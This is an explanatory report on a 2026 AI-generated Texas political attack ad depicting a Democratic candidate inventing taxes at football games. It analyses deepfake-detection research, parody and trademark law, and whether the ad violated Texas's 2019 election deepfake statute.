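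The conclusion that the ad deceives no one is harder to defend. Some people who watched it on their phones may not have met the "reasonable person" standard, and even a viewer who gets the joke can come away believing something false.

### What a viewer could get wrong

A fake video of a candidate can make people think the event it shows happened. It can also give them a false idea of what the candidate believes, even if they know the event is invented. And it can make them less willing to trust footage in general, including genuine footage. Blakemore's defense addresses only the first problem.

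The brisket tax is unlikely to confuse many viewers about the event or Goodwin's beliefs, because it appears beside a happiness tax in a scene built on a pun. Viewers might conclude that Goodwin likes taxes, but Patrick could have made that charge in an ordinary speech.

Some cities really do tax soda, so the ad's soda tax could mislead people only about Goodwin's beliefs. A viewer might recognize immediately that the stadium is fake and still assume she had proposed something similar, since satire usually exaggerates a position its target holds.

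Campaigns sometimes encourage that assumption. When Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, released an AI ad about the incumbent, Maura Healey, his spokeswoman called it a parody but insisted that there was "nothing funny or fake about its substance", according to WBUR (2026). Patrick made a milder version of the same claim in his caption, which presented the scenes as the Democrats' "failed playbook". If the ad previews what Goodwin would do in office, its substance can be false even if the staging is silly.

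The Citizens for Sanity ad with the singing Talarico is a clearer case. Probably very few viewers thought he had put on a dress and performed a show tune, but the lyrics, about "changing the gender of all your offspring", suggest a position he does not hold. Tuquero notes that Talarico said in a June 8 interview that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors.

Suppose Patrick's campaign had made a more restrained video, in which a deepfake of Goodwin tells a town hall that Texas should tax incomes above $500,000 to raise teachers' pay. Goodwin campaigned on higher teacher pay, and Massachusetts voters approved a surtax on million-dollar incomes in 2022. Texas's constitution bans an income tax, but candidates often propose changing the constitution, so the ban would give viewers little reason to doubt the clip. The video could mislead people about both the event and her beliefs, and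 the first premise of Blakemore's argument would be false.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) also identifies plausible fakes as the main danger. Most of the deepfakes in the study reached small audiences, and their number was less of a concern than the few images credible enough to pass as evidence. The Labor Day ad, by contrast, reached a large audience with mostly implausible content.

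Blakemore's argument doesn't address one part of Goodwin's complaint, the damage to trust in genuine footage. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that the main harm from AI media is that bad actors can dismiss something real as another deepfake, not that people will fall for it. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, made the same point to Michigan Public (2026). Researchers call this ability to dismiss real material as fake the "liar's dividend".

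In an experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a real, unaltered video of an actor playing a local official who admits taking a bribe. Of the 39 viewers who got no warning, 35 judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 25 of the 38 who were falsely warned that it was a deepfake. In a later experiment, with a vegan influencer who confesses to eating meat, the same false warning lowered the share only from 83 to 79 percent.

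So calling a genuine recording a deepfake can sometimes discredit it. A single football joke probably adds very little to that problem, though the effect is impossible to measure. Goodwin's point is stronger against a whole season of such ads than against this one.

### How well people spot political deepfakes

Blakemore's second premise is partly a claim about what viewers can detect, and a fair amount of research addresses that. The most relevant study, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024), reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants.

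In one study, 501 people judged 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. With full video and sound, they correctly identified 85 percent of the real speeches and 87 percent of the deepfakes. With only a transcript, they were right 57 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. They relied more on how the politician looked and sounded than on what he said.

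In another experiment, 302 people judged better fakes without being told how many to expect. They spotted 83 percent of the deepfakes that used a voice actor and 72 percent of those that used a synthetic voice trained on the two presidents. A separate set of videos included some satire, and people spotted 83 percent of the deepfakes in that set too, so the satire was no easier to catch than the serious fakes with a voice actor, though the sets differed in other ways.

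These results give Blakemore's position some support, since most people caught most of the fakes. But Trump's and Biden's voices are far more familiar than Goodwin's was, and the fakes date from 2023 or earlier, since when the tools have improved a great deal. However, the fakes used ordinary presidential speeches, which had no absurd details like a happiness tax to help people recognize them as fake.

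People have particular trouble detecting fake voices. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who detected 73 percent of the fakes. Giving them examples beforehand improved their results only slightly.

It also matters whether people know to look for fakes, as they do in most such studies. Groh and colleagues describe an experiment by another team that first asked participants how likable a video was, and then whether the person in it was real. Accuracy was 51 percent. Those videos showed unknown people rather than politicians, but someone scrolling through X is in a similar frame of mind.

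People can also fail to spot a fake without believing it. Groh and colleagues summarize a study in which viewers of a Barack Obama deepfake were more likely to feel uncertain than misled. That result fits Goodwin's remark about fact and fiction better than it fits her charge of deception.

### The iProov figure

The Current supported Goodwin's point with a much more alarming figure from a "recent" survey by the company iProov, in which fewer than 0.1 percent of respondents "reliably identified" the deepfakes they saw. If that meant that 999 people in 1,000 can't recognize a deepfake, very few people would qualify as Blakemore's reasonable viewer.

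iProov's *Most Consumers Can’t Identify AI-Generated Fakes; Take the Deepfake Detection Test* (2025) reports that the company showed a mixture of real and fake images and videos to 2,000 people in Britain and the United States, and 0.1 percent of them, about two people, got every item right. Someone who caught all the deepfakes but mistook one real photograph for a fake counted as a failure, so the figure doesn't show how many people caught every deepfake. The release was 19 months old when the Current cited it.

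The share of perfect scores depends heavily on the length of the test. Suppose each person has the same chance of judging any one item correctly, and the answers are independent. People who guess at random on 10 items will get a perfect score about 0.1 percent of the time (0.5¹⁰). People who are right 80 percent of the time will get a perfect score at about the same rate on 31 items (0.8³¹). iProov's release gives neither the number of items nor the average accuracy, so its headline figure could have come from viewers who were guessing or from viewers who were usually right.

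Which?, a British consumer organization, asked 514 adults to judge three videos each, and 70 percent made at least one mistake. The other 30 percent had perfect scores, 300 times the share in iProov's test. Under the same simple assumptions, this implies that participants judged about 67 percent of individual videos correctly.

The identity-verification company Veriff reported an average of 55 percent on its quiz of 12 photos and videos, according to Biometric Update's *Veriff dares you to take the Deepfake Quiz*. At that rate only about 0.08 percent of people would get all 12 right. So iProov's participants may have done badly, but nobody can tell from the perfect scores.

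iProov also has something to sell. It provides biometric identity verification, and its release recommends that organizations adopt such technology because people can no longer rely on their own eyes. This gives it a reason to lead with the most frightening statistic. The release has more useful findings further down, including that participants were 36 percent less likely to identify a fake video correctly than a fake image. It also reports that 39 percent of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes. That is a measure of awareness, though, and someone who has never heard the word may still notice that a stadium looks wrong.

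### Whether a known fake still changes opinions

Suppose that Blakemore is right and nearly everyone recognized the football scenes as fake. The ad could still have hurt Goodwin.

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on labels, participants often relied on a video they knew was fake. In the first experiment, 52 people saw a deepfake of the official's confession after a warning and agreed that it was fake. Of these, 28 (54 percent) still cited the video as a reason to think him guilty, compared with 12 percent of a group that saw a version with the incriminating words drowned out. Among people who recognized the fake, the figure was 45 percent in the second experiment and 50 percent in the third.

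A larger study found something similar when the target did not appear in the video. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in Britain a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman who says she saw a local politician driving the car. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced the video's effect considerably, but warned viewers still rated the politician as more likely to be guilty than people who never saw the video did.

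Neither study tested jokes. A pun about taxes gives a viewer much less to believe than a confession or an eyewitness account. Clark and Lewandowsky say it is unclear whether reactions to satirical deepfakes carry over to serious ones, so reactions to serious deepfakes may not carry over to satirical ones either.

An experiment published in 2021 by Tom Dobber and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam comes closer to the Labor Day ad. They made a deepfake of Sybrand Buma, a Dutch Christian Democrat, in which he appears to make a tasteless joke about the crucifixion. Among 278 participants, those who saw it thought worse of Buma than those who didn't, but the two groups viewed his party about the same. Few viewers realized the clip was fake, so the result shows the effect of a believable deepfake, not of a recognized parody.

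The best evidence about parody that viewers recognize as parody predates deepfakes. After the 2008 election, Jody Baumgartner and colleagues studied young adults' reactions to Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin on *Saturday Night Live*. Approval of Palin fell more among those who had seen Fey's version of the vice-presidential debate than among those who followed the debate through other coverage. People chose what to watch, so some of the difference may have existed before they watched.

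Viewers knew they were watching a comedian, but one of Fey's lines, "I can see Russia from my house", later circulated as something Palin had said. Palin's own remark was that you can see Russia from land in Alaska. People forgot the line came from a comedian because it resembled that remark, and the same could conceivably happen with the soda tax on a small scale.

There is decent evidence that open satire and fakes that viewers know are fake can each lower opinions of their target, but no experiment measured how this ad affected opinions of Goodwin.

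### How the law protects parody

In American law, an ad can hurt its target and still be protected parody. The leading case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988.

In 1983 Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed a mock liquor advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a prominent Baptist minister and conservative activist, describes his "first time" as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom told readers not to take it seriously. Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have understood the page as describing actual facts, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

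The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure cannot collect damages for the distress a parody causes without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that political cartoonists have always set out to wound, and that a rule against "outrageous" speech would let jurors punish whatever they found distasteful. So under *Hustler*, it would not matter whether Patrick's ad was cruel or whether he hoped it would cost Goodwin votes.

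The Texas Supreme Court went further in 2004, in *New Times v. Isaacks*. The Dallas Observer had published a made-up story about a judge and a prosecutor who jail a six-year-old over a book report on *Where the Wild Things Are*. The story included invented quotations and was not labeled as satire, and some readers believed it. The court still ruled for the newspaper. It asked how a person of ordinary intelligence would understand the whole article, and did not treat some readers' confusion as decisive.

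That is close to Blakemore's argument, and it suggests that a civil suit by Goodwin over the football video would have been unlikely to succeed. She does not appear to have brought one. Her complaint was criminal, and under the 2019 law it depended partly on whether Patrick had an "intent to deceive".

Realistic AI doesn't obviously change the legal test, which has always depended on what a reasonable audience would understand. The federal judge who blocked most of California's deepfake law in 2024 compared today's online videos to earlier newspaper advertisements and political cartoons. But AI can change the result of the test, because a lifelike video looks like a recording. The Hustler parody was a printed page, which could not serve as evidence that the outhouse encounter it described had happened. A parodist using lifelike video has to do more to signal the joke, and a court would find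 no such signals in the dull town-hall clip about an income tax.

If a reasonable viewer could take a deepfake for fact, the actual malice requirement also protects its maker less than it protects a careless journalist. A reporter may misquote someone by honest mistake, but a person who uses a computer to generate footage of Goodwin knows that she never did what it shows.

The law offers less protection against false impressions of a candidate's beliefs. The ad's most misleading joke, which suggests that Goodwin favors a soda tax, is one of the hardest to sue over. If a viewer recognizes the stadium as fake but believes she supports the tax, a court would probably treat that as ordinary campaign exaggeration. Wrongly attributing a tax proposal to a politician may not even be defamatory, since many respectable people support taxes.

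### The universities' brands

Democrats also objected to the ad's use of three universities' branding. Goodwin told the Current that Democratic colleagues had alerted the University of Texas at Austin that Patrick was using its brand without written consent. According to The Gilmer Mirror, State Rep. Terry Canales, a Democrat from Edinburg, asked the presidents of all three schools whether they had authorized the use and wanted them to seek the ad's removal if they hadn't.

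All three universities have rules that the ad seems to break. Texas A&M forbids using its symbols, uniforms, landmarks and athletics to promote a candidate, and "12th Man" is part of its registered trademark. Texas Tech requires written permission to use its trademarks, which include "Guns Up" and several Masked Rider designs, in connection with a candidate. UT bars unlicensed advertisers from using marks such as the Longhorn silhouette.

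Two of the schools had recently taken action against much smaller targets. In May the Texas A&M System sent a cease-and-desist letter to a Muslim educational organization in North Texas that called itself "TexAM University". In July UT sued a meat market in Corpus Christi over its use of the Longhorn silhouette.

Acting against Patrick would have been harder, both legally and politically. A university's policy doesn't bind an outsider who never agreed to it, so a school would have had to rely mainly on trademark law. To prove infringement, a trademark owner generally has to show that the use is likely to confuse people about who made, sponsored or approved something. Customers might well think that UT had licensed a meat market's logo, but viewers are less likely to think that it approved an attack ad that named Patrick's campaign as its sponsor.

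Courts have also given political ads considerable latitude. In 2000, Ralph Nader's presidential campaign imitated MasterCard's "Priceless" commercials to mock the cost of political fundraising. MasterCard sued, and a federal judge in New York ruled for Nader in 2004. The judge found that the ad was unlikely to cause confusion and treated it as political speech rather than commerce.

The Supreme Court narrowed the parody defense in trademark law in 2023, in a case about a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle. Someone who uses another company's trademark to brand their own product no longer gets a special exemption for parody, although courts still consider the parody when deciding whether buyers would be confused. Patrick used the 12th Man as part of the ad's setting, not to brand his campaign, so the ruling probably would not have hurt him much.

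Calling the ad a parody would have helped Patrick less against the universities than against Goodwin, because the ad used football traditions to make jokes about Democrats. In copyright law, courts are more forgiving of a parody that makes fun of what it borrows, and a judge might give the same distinction some weight in a trademark case. But Nader won even though his ad was also mainly about politicians.

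State law separately bars public universities from using their resources to support a candidate. Andrew Cates, a Texas campaign and election lawyer, told the Tribune that the schools' appearance in the ad did not by itself show a violation, because the law restricts what the universities do. The schools did not answer when the Tribune asked whether their employees or resources were involved in making the ad. Patrick's campaign did not respond when asked if it had sought permission.

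Someone at Texas A&M promptly told Canales's office that officials would look into the matter. UT and Texas Tech had not replied by September 11, and no later reply from any of the three appears to be public. Cates had said he would be surprised if the universities asked Patrick to take the ad down, since they had "a lot to lose politically and financially". By September 20, the post was gone from X.

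## Whether the ad broke Texas's 2019 deepfake law

Patrick probably did not commit the crime Goodwin accused him of. The 2019 law applies only within 30 days of an election, and the Labor Day ad disappeared from X 44 days before the November 3 election. Goodwin instead counted the 30 days back from the start of voting, and no Texas court seems to have endorsed that reading. Even on her count, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the people who made the ad meant to deceive voters.

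### What the law forbids

Texas has had a criminal law on election deepfakes since September 1, 2019. According to Digital Watch, it was the first state to adopt one. An early news report on the ad wrongly stated that no law governed AI in political ads.

The offense appears in section 255.004 of the Texas Legislature's *Election Code*. A prosecutor has to prove all of these elements:

- The defendant created a "deep fake video", meaning one "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality".
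- The defendant caused the video's publication or distribution.
- The publication or distribution took place "within 30 days of an election".
- The defendant acted "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election".

The offense is a Class A misdemeanor, the same grade that HB 366 proposed, so it can bring up to a year in jail.

The law does not mention AI, so a deceptive video made with a lookalike actor could also qualify. It covers only video, so a cloned voice in a radio ad or a doctored photograph could not. According to Digital Watch, the law applies to state races but not federal ones. That excludes the U.S. Senate race, which dominated ad spending in Texas and produced several AI ads. The fake Talarico therefore could not have supported a charge against Patrick, but the fake Goodwin and Hinojosa could have, because both women were running for state office.

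Patrick was presiding over the Senate when it passed the bill, SB 751. Senators approved it 31-0 in April 2019, the House passed an amended version 141-3 in May, and the Senate accepted the changes 30-0, according to the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* (2019). Goodwin was then in her first session in the House. Patrick's role reveals little about his own views, because a lieutenant governor has little reason to block a bill that no senator opposes.

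### Who made the video, and what they intended

Two parts of the offense would have been easy to prove. The ad shows Goodwin inventing taxes at a football game, which never happened, and it was plainly meant to hurt her chances. Blakemore told the New York Times that the campaign made the material "to entertain", but a campaign can both entertain people and try to win their votes.

Proving who created the video would have taken more work. In the affidavit that Leggio quotes, Goodwin accused Patrick of posting it, but the law also requires the person who causes publication to have created the video, and nobody has publicly identified its maker. If an outside firm made the ad and Patrick's staff posted it on X, a prosecutor would have needed evidence connecting the two. Texas's general rules on accomplices would have helped the prosecutor, since a person who directs someone else to commit a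 crime can also be guilty of it.

Talarico had tried to make this easier to prove. His 2025 bill, *H.B. No. 2795*, would have covered anyone who "creates or causes to be created" a deepfake and then publishes it. Under that wording, a candidate who ordered a video from a consultant would clearly have counted legally as its creator. The bill did not become law.

Intent to deceive is the hardest element to prove. Goodwin swore that Patrick posted the video "to deceive Texans, injure a candidate, or influence the result of an election". The "or" makes her statement looser than the law. Intent to injure a candidate is not enough, and most attack ads are made with that intent. The maker must also have intended to deceive people when creating the video, whereas the affidavit describes Patrick's intent when he posted it.

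Blakemore argued that no reasonable person could mistake the ads for anything but parody, which doesn't quite match the law either. The Texas definition depends on whether the maker intended to deceive, not on how a reasonable viewer would understand the video. In theory, a campaign could be guilty or innocent regardless of how many people its video fooled.

Jurors would have had to infer the intent mostly from the video. Its absurd details suggest a joke, though the missing AI label is weak evidence of an intent to deceive. Messages between the campaign and whoever made the ad would have been much better evidence, but none are public. A prosecutor could have used, for example, a message from a consultant saying that viewers would believe the soda tax was real.

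It is also unclear whether intending to mislead viewers about Goodwin's beliefs, but not the event, would be enough. The definition concerns a fake action, so a court would probably require an intent to deceive people about that action.

### Counting the 30 days

Blakemore also denied that the campaign had published or distributed the ads within 30 days of the election. He was right if "the election" means the one on November 3. Patrick posted the football video on September 5, 59 days before that date, and the holiday weekend ended 57 days before it. The 30-day window opened on October 4, two weeks after the posts were no longer up.

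Goodwin counted the 30 days back from the start of in-person early voting on October 19. That put the start of the window at September 19, the day she filed the complaint, when both ads were still on X. Her campaign said they came down the next day, so by this count they were inside the window for two days at most.

The affidavit also mentioned that mail ballots were about to go out. This suggests an even earlier starting point, because federal law requires election officials to send ballots to military and overseas voters at least 45 days before a federal election. In 2026 that deadline was also September 19. If an election begins when officials send the first ballots, the window opened in August and the football video was first posted within it.

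| Date from which the 30 days count back | Window opens | Posting of the football ad, September 5 | Ads still online, September 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election day, November 3 | October 4 | Outside | Outside |
| Start of early voting, October 19 | September 19 | Outside | Inside |
| Deadline for overseas ballots, September 19 | August 20 | Inside | Inside |

Section 255.004 does not define when an election begins, but the rest of the Election Code suggests that it begins on election day. The Code sets the early voting period by counting back from that day. Chapter 255 limits what broadcasters can charge for political ads in the 60 days "preceding" a general election, and stations count those days from election day.

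A 2023 bill that passed the Senate, available from the Texas Legislature, would have replaced the window with a period beginning 90 days before "the date of the election". The senators may have thought the old phrase was unclear, or they may only have been tidying it while they lengthened the period. Courts usually infer little from bills that fail. But the Labor Day ad appeared 59 days before the election, so this bill, which passed the chamber Patrick led, would have removed his best defense.

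Two 2025 bills went further and would have removed the time limit. One was by Talarico and the other, *H.B. No. 401*, was by González, a fellow House Democrat. González's bill would have left the rest of the offense unchanged.

No Texas court seems to have decided what "within 30 days of an election" means in this law. The closest rulings concern whether states may let people vote before the day Congress set for federal elections. In *Foster v. Love* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court described an election as the combined actions of voters and officials meant to make a final selection of an officeholder. In *Voting Integrity Project v. Bomer* (2000), the federal appeals court that covers Texas upheld the state's early voting because that final selection still happens on election day. Goodwin could have argued that early votes are part of those combined actions, though Patrick could have replied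 that the election takes place when the actions are complete.

A court would probably have resolved any doubt about how to count the law's 30 days in Patrick's favor. Since 2015, Texas has required courts to do this for defendants under most criminal statutes outside the Penal Code, and the deepfake offense is in the Election Code. People also need to be able to work out in advance what is criminal, and most people who read "30 days" before an election would look up the election date and count back.

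### Whether leaving a post online counts as publishing it

Even if a court had counted back from the start of early voting, the football ad would have gone up two weeks before the law's window opened. Goodwin would have needed to show that leaving it on X amounted to publishing or distributing it again.

Her argument has some appeal. X sends the video to another viewer every time someone opens the post, which is distribution in an ordinary sense of the word. The opposite reading would also let a candidate legally post a convincing deepfake 31 days before the election and leave it up until the polls closed.

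But the wording of a neighboring section counts against her. Section 255.001, on the "paid for by" line, forbids people to "continue to use" ads that lack the required information and refers to a "continuing violation". The deepfake offense has no such language. Judges tend to treat such a difference as deliberate, especially between sections of the same chapter.

Defamation law offers a rough comparison. Under the single publication rule, an article counts as published once, when it first appears, however long it stays available. In 2007 the federal appeals court that covers Texas predicted that Texas courts would apply this rule to online articles. The rule exists mainly to keep the deadline for civil lawsuits from restarting indefinitely, so it would not bind a judge in a criminal case, but it shows that courts have been unwilling to treat a web page as newly published every day.

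Mirto, Goodwin's communications director, said taking the ads down "seems like an admission of guilt". It could equally have been a precaution. Nobody knew how a court would treat a post that was still online when the window opened on October 4, so a careful lawyer might have advised deleting the ads by then even if the campaign believed they were legal.

The second AI ad raises the same issues. If Patrick had first posted it on September 19, Goodwin would not have needed the argument about leaving posts online, but she would still have needed a court to count from early voting. Nothing suggests that he first posted it that day.

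### Whether the law would survive a challenge

A prosecution might have ended before trial, because the 2019 law may be unconstitutional. The most relevant case concerns another part of section 255.004, which made it a crime to misrepresent the source of a campaign message.

Prosecutors in Collin County, north of Dallas, had charged John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist, over text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. He asked the courts to throw out the law before any trial, and in September 2024 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, did so. McClure (2024) wrote the opinion in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford* for six of the nine judges.

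The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in free-speech law. The state must show that it has a compelling reason to restrict speech and has chosen the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. McClure accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in protecting elections from dishonesty. The law failed because it covered too much other speech, including anonymous messages and true ones. A lower court had pointed out that the law could cover a campaign volunteer who texted voters from an anonymized number, according to the Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex Parte* (2023).

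One phrase McClure criticized requires an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. Influencing elections is the essence of political speech, McClure wrote, so the phrase excludes almost nothing. The deepfake offense contains the same phrase.

However, the deepfake offense has limits that the other provision lacked. It covers only videos of events that never happened, and only when the maker intended to deceive. Keller, concurring in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), focused mostly on the danger to parody and pen names, and suggested that a version limited to something like asserting a fact might avoid serious constitutional problems. Requiring intent to deceive has a similar effect, since an honest parodist doesn't have that intent.

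The 30-day window also makes the law easier to defend. Courts generally prefer that people answer false speech with true speech, but McClure acknowledged that this might not always be an adequate remedy. When a deepfake appears the weekend before an election, the target may have no time to answer it. Goodwin, however, replied to the football ad on Facebook three days after Patrick posted it, with eight weeks left in the campaign. She wanted the window to open earlier, but that would have made the law harder to defend.

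The law still has weak points. It doesn't require the deception to concern anything important, a fault McClure also found in the other provision. A video that falsely showed a candidate feeding ducks could qualify if someone made it to fool voters into liking him. A judge could also decide that requiring labels, as HB 366 would have done, or relying on defamation suits would protect voters with less damage to free speech.

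The court had struck down a campaign rule from this chapter before, in *John Doe v. The State of Texas*, a case about a flyer attacking a Dallas city council member. Johnson wrote that opinion, which overturned an earlier version of section 255.001. But three of the judges who took part in the Stafford decision, including Keller, left the court at the end of 2024 after losing primaries. The lone dissenter in Stafford, Kevin Yeary, thought the source rule prohibited a kind of fraud that the First Amendment might not protect at all, according to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024). A judge who shared that view would probably uphold the deepfake law.

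### The California and Minnesota cases

California's laws have done badly in court. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down a law that would have required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). He relied on the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. That statute would not protect a candidate who posted his own ad.

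California's other law is more relevant because it restricted the people who distributed deceptive election material. Mendez mostly blocked it in 2024, partly because it required labels on satire, and ruled against it again in 2025. MPR News (2026) reported that the court acted on First Amendment grounds. The California law applied as early as 120 days before an election and covered more than video, so its failure does not mean the narrower Texas law would fail too. But California's penalties were civil, and judges may be even less forgiving of a law that carries jail time.

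Minnesota's law has stayed in force, though not because a court found it constitutional. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as Mr Reagan, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, challenged it in court. Kohls had made a parody of Kamala Harris with an AI-generated voice. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was a parody, and Franson shared Musk's post, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

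The Minnesota law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026), a federal appeals court held in February 2026 that Kohls could not challenge the law because he had labeled his videos as parody, so the law did not apply to them. Franson lost because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

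This would not have helped Patrick much, because his ad apparently had no label. Under a law like Minnesota's, he would have had to rely on Blakemore's argument about the reasonable viewer.

In the Minnesota case, the state filed statements from two experts that counter-speech is not enough to undo the effects of a deepfake. The judge threw out one statement because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Texas would need sound evidence on the same point, probably more than the common-sense claim that lies spread quickly.

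Musk's company X has also sued over the Minnesota law. Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* that a judge refused in December 2025 to rule early in X's favor because the company had not shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw describes X's free-speech claim as still active but on hold.

The most worrying ruling for Texas was *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, an August 2026 case about a Minnesota law unrelated to deepfakes. The law made it a crime to spread information about voting that the speaker knew was false, with the intent of keeping someone from voting. Stras (2026) rejected the idea that knowingly false speech about elections has no constitutional protection. A state can punish fraud, Stras wrote, but fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed by it, whereas the Minnesota law required only intent.

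The Texas deepfake law has the same gap, because a prosecutor has to prove that the maker intended to deceive people but not that anyone believed the video. Under Stras's reasoning, Texas could not defend the law simply by calling a deceptive deepfake fraud, and the law would have to pass strict scrutiny. The comparison has limits. The Minnesota plaintiffs were arguing about a disputed point of law, whether certain felons could vote, while whether Goodwin proposed a brisket tax at a football game is a question of fact. The appeals court that decided the Minnesota cases also has no authority over Texas.

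The 2019 law therefore has a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge than the laws that courts have struck down, but it is far from safe. A judge in Patrick's case might have avoided the constitutional issue by ruling that the ad appeared too early for the law to apply.

### What happened to the complaint

As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported an arrest, a charge or a court ruling, and neither the Travis County Sheriff's Office nor any prosecutor appeared to have announced a decision.

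The sheriff may not have made the final decision. Under a 2015 law, a unit of the Texas Rangers, a branch of the state police, can investigate campaign crimes connected with state office, so the complaint could have moved to another agency without any announcement. The law also places any trial in the county where the defendant lived. Patrick built his career in the Houston area, so his trial would probably not have been in Travis County, which is heavily Democratic.

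Texas prosecutors generally have two years to bring a misdemeanor charge, so one remains possible until September 2028. A charge seems unlikely, given the ad's timing and the difficulty of proving intent to deceive.

No earlier prosecution under the 2019 law seems to have attracted public attention. Digital Watch reports that critics consider the law hard to enforce because it applies only during a short window and requires proof of intent. Goodwin's complaint faced both problems.

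## Whether Republicans turned to AI attack ads

Four days after Patrick posted the football video, the San Antonio Current wrote that he and Paxton had "resorted" to phony AI footage. It attributed this to tightening polls and an apparent failure to discredit their Democratic rivals with damaging claims. Talarico's spokesman, JT Ennis, told the paper that Paxton was using deepfakes because he couldn't win on the facts.

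Leaving the polls aside, the charge combines several testable claims: that Republicans used AI attack ads more than Democrats did, that such ads became more common during 2026, and that Republicans shared a strategy. The word "resorted" also implies that Patrick and Paxton tried AI only after other attacks had failed.

Good evidence supports the first two claims. The Trump White House gave Republicans a common example to follow, but no public evidence shows that they planned their ads together. The word "resorted" doesn't fit the order of events, because Texas Republicans had been using AI against one another since January.

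### The Texas ads from January to September

Paxton's mid-January video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett portrayed Cornyn as working too closely with Democrats. Cornyn's campaign released its video of Wesley Hunt and the Pomeranian on January 21. In March, during the runoff between Cornyn and Paxton, Cornyn's campaign released the "Love Shack" parody. FOX 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated 'Love Shack' parody ad* describes Paxton's likeness in a car with two women labeled "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". The lyrics refer to an Uber account under a false name that came up at Paxton's impeachment trial in 2023.

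The main Texas examples are these:

| Date in 2026 | Maker | Target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | Paxton's campaign | Cornyn and Crockett | The two dance together |
| January 21 | Cornyn's campaign | Hunt | Hunt parades a Pomeranian |
| March 11 | NRSC | Talarico | Talarico reads his old posts aloud |
| Later in March | Cornyn's campaign | Paxton | Paxton drives with two "mistresses" |
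| June | Citizens for Sanity | Talarico | Six ads, including the show tune |
| September 5 | Patrick's campaign | Goodwin, Hinojosa and Talarico | The three spoil football games |
| By September 9 | Paxton's campaign | Talarico | Talarico rewrites the Bible |

Three of the first four videos attacked Republicans, as did Kat Wall's video about her primary opponent, state Rep. Angelia Orr. Wall's video used deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping to portray Orr as a friend of foreign adversaries, according to The Texas Tribune.

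Similar AI ads appeared in Republican primaries elsewhere. In Kentucky, an ad showed Rep. Thomas Massie dining and holding hands with left-wing Democrats Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Massie's side used AI to show his challenger abandoning Trump in a foxhole, Axios reported. In Alabama, a candidate for lieutenant governor made an ad in which an AI raccoon claims to share his opponent's bed. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that people widely called the raccoon ad creepy.

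These ads are evidence against the idea that Republicans took up AI because ordinary attacks on Democrats had failed. Paxton used AI against a Republican senator eight months before "King James", his September ad about Talarico, and Patrick had been running AI ads since June. The Current gave no evidence of its own that the earlier attacks had failed. Disappointing results could still have led either campaign to use AI more.

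Little public information is available about what the Texas ads cost. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) says that Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure purchase for the show-tune ad on June 9. The group's AI ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, according to Tuquero, though an impression means only that the ad appeared on a screen.

A photo caption in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) lists Paxton among candidates "pouring cash" into such ads. But his campaign spent only about $670,000 on ads of every kind between September 28 and October 11, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). In the same two weeks, Talarico's campaign spent $16.6 million and outside groups spent $74 million. Paxton may have spent more on "King James" in early September,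 but outside groups supplied most of the money for on-air attacks against Talarico.

### Real posts and invented words

The NRSC defended its March video by saying that the words were Talarico's. An unnamed source familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that the committee had only helped voters visualize them (*Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*). The Washington Examiner reported that the committee had used the same method in 2025, when it turned a quotation from Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, into a deepfake.

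Most of the Talarico script comes from posts he wrote in 2013 and 2021. But the fake Talarico also praises the posts, with remarks such as "oh, this one is so touching", and Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever said those things. The source had no comment on the additions. The few added words make Talarico look delighted with posts that the NRSC wanted voters to dislike.

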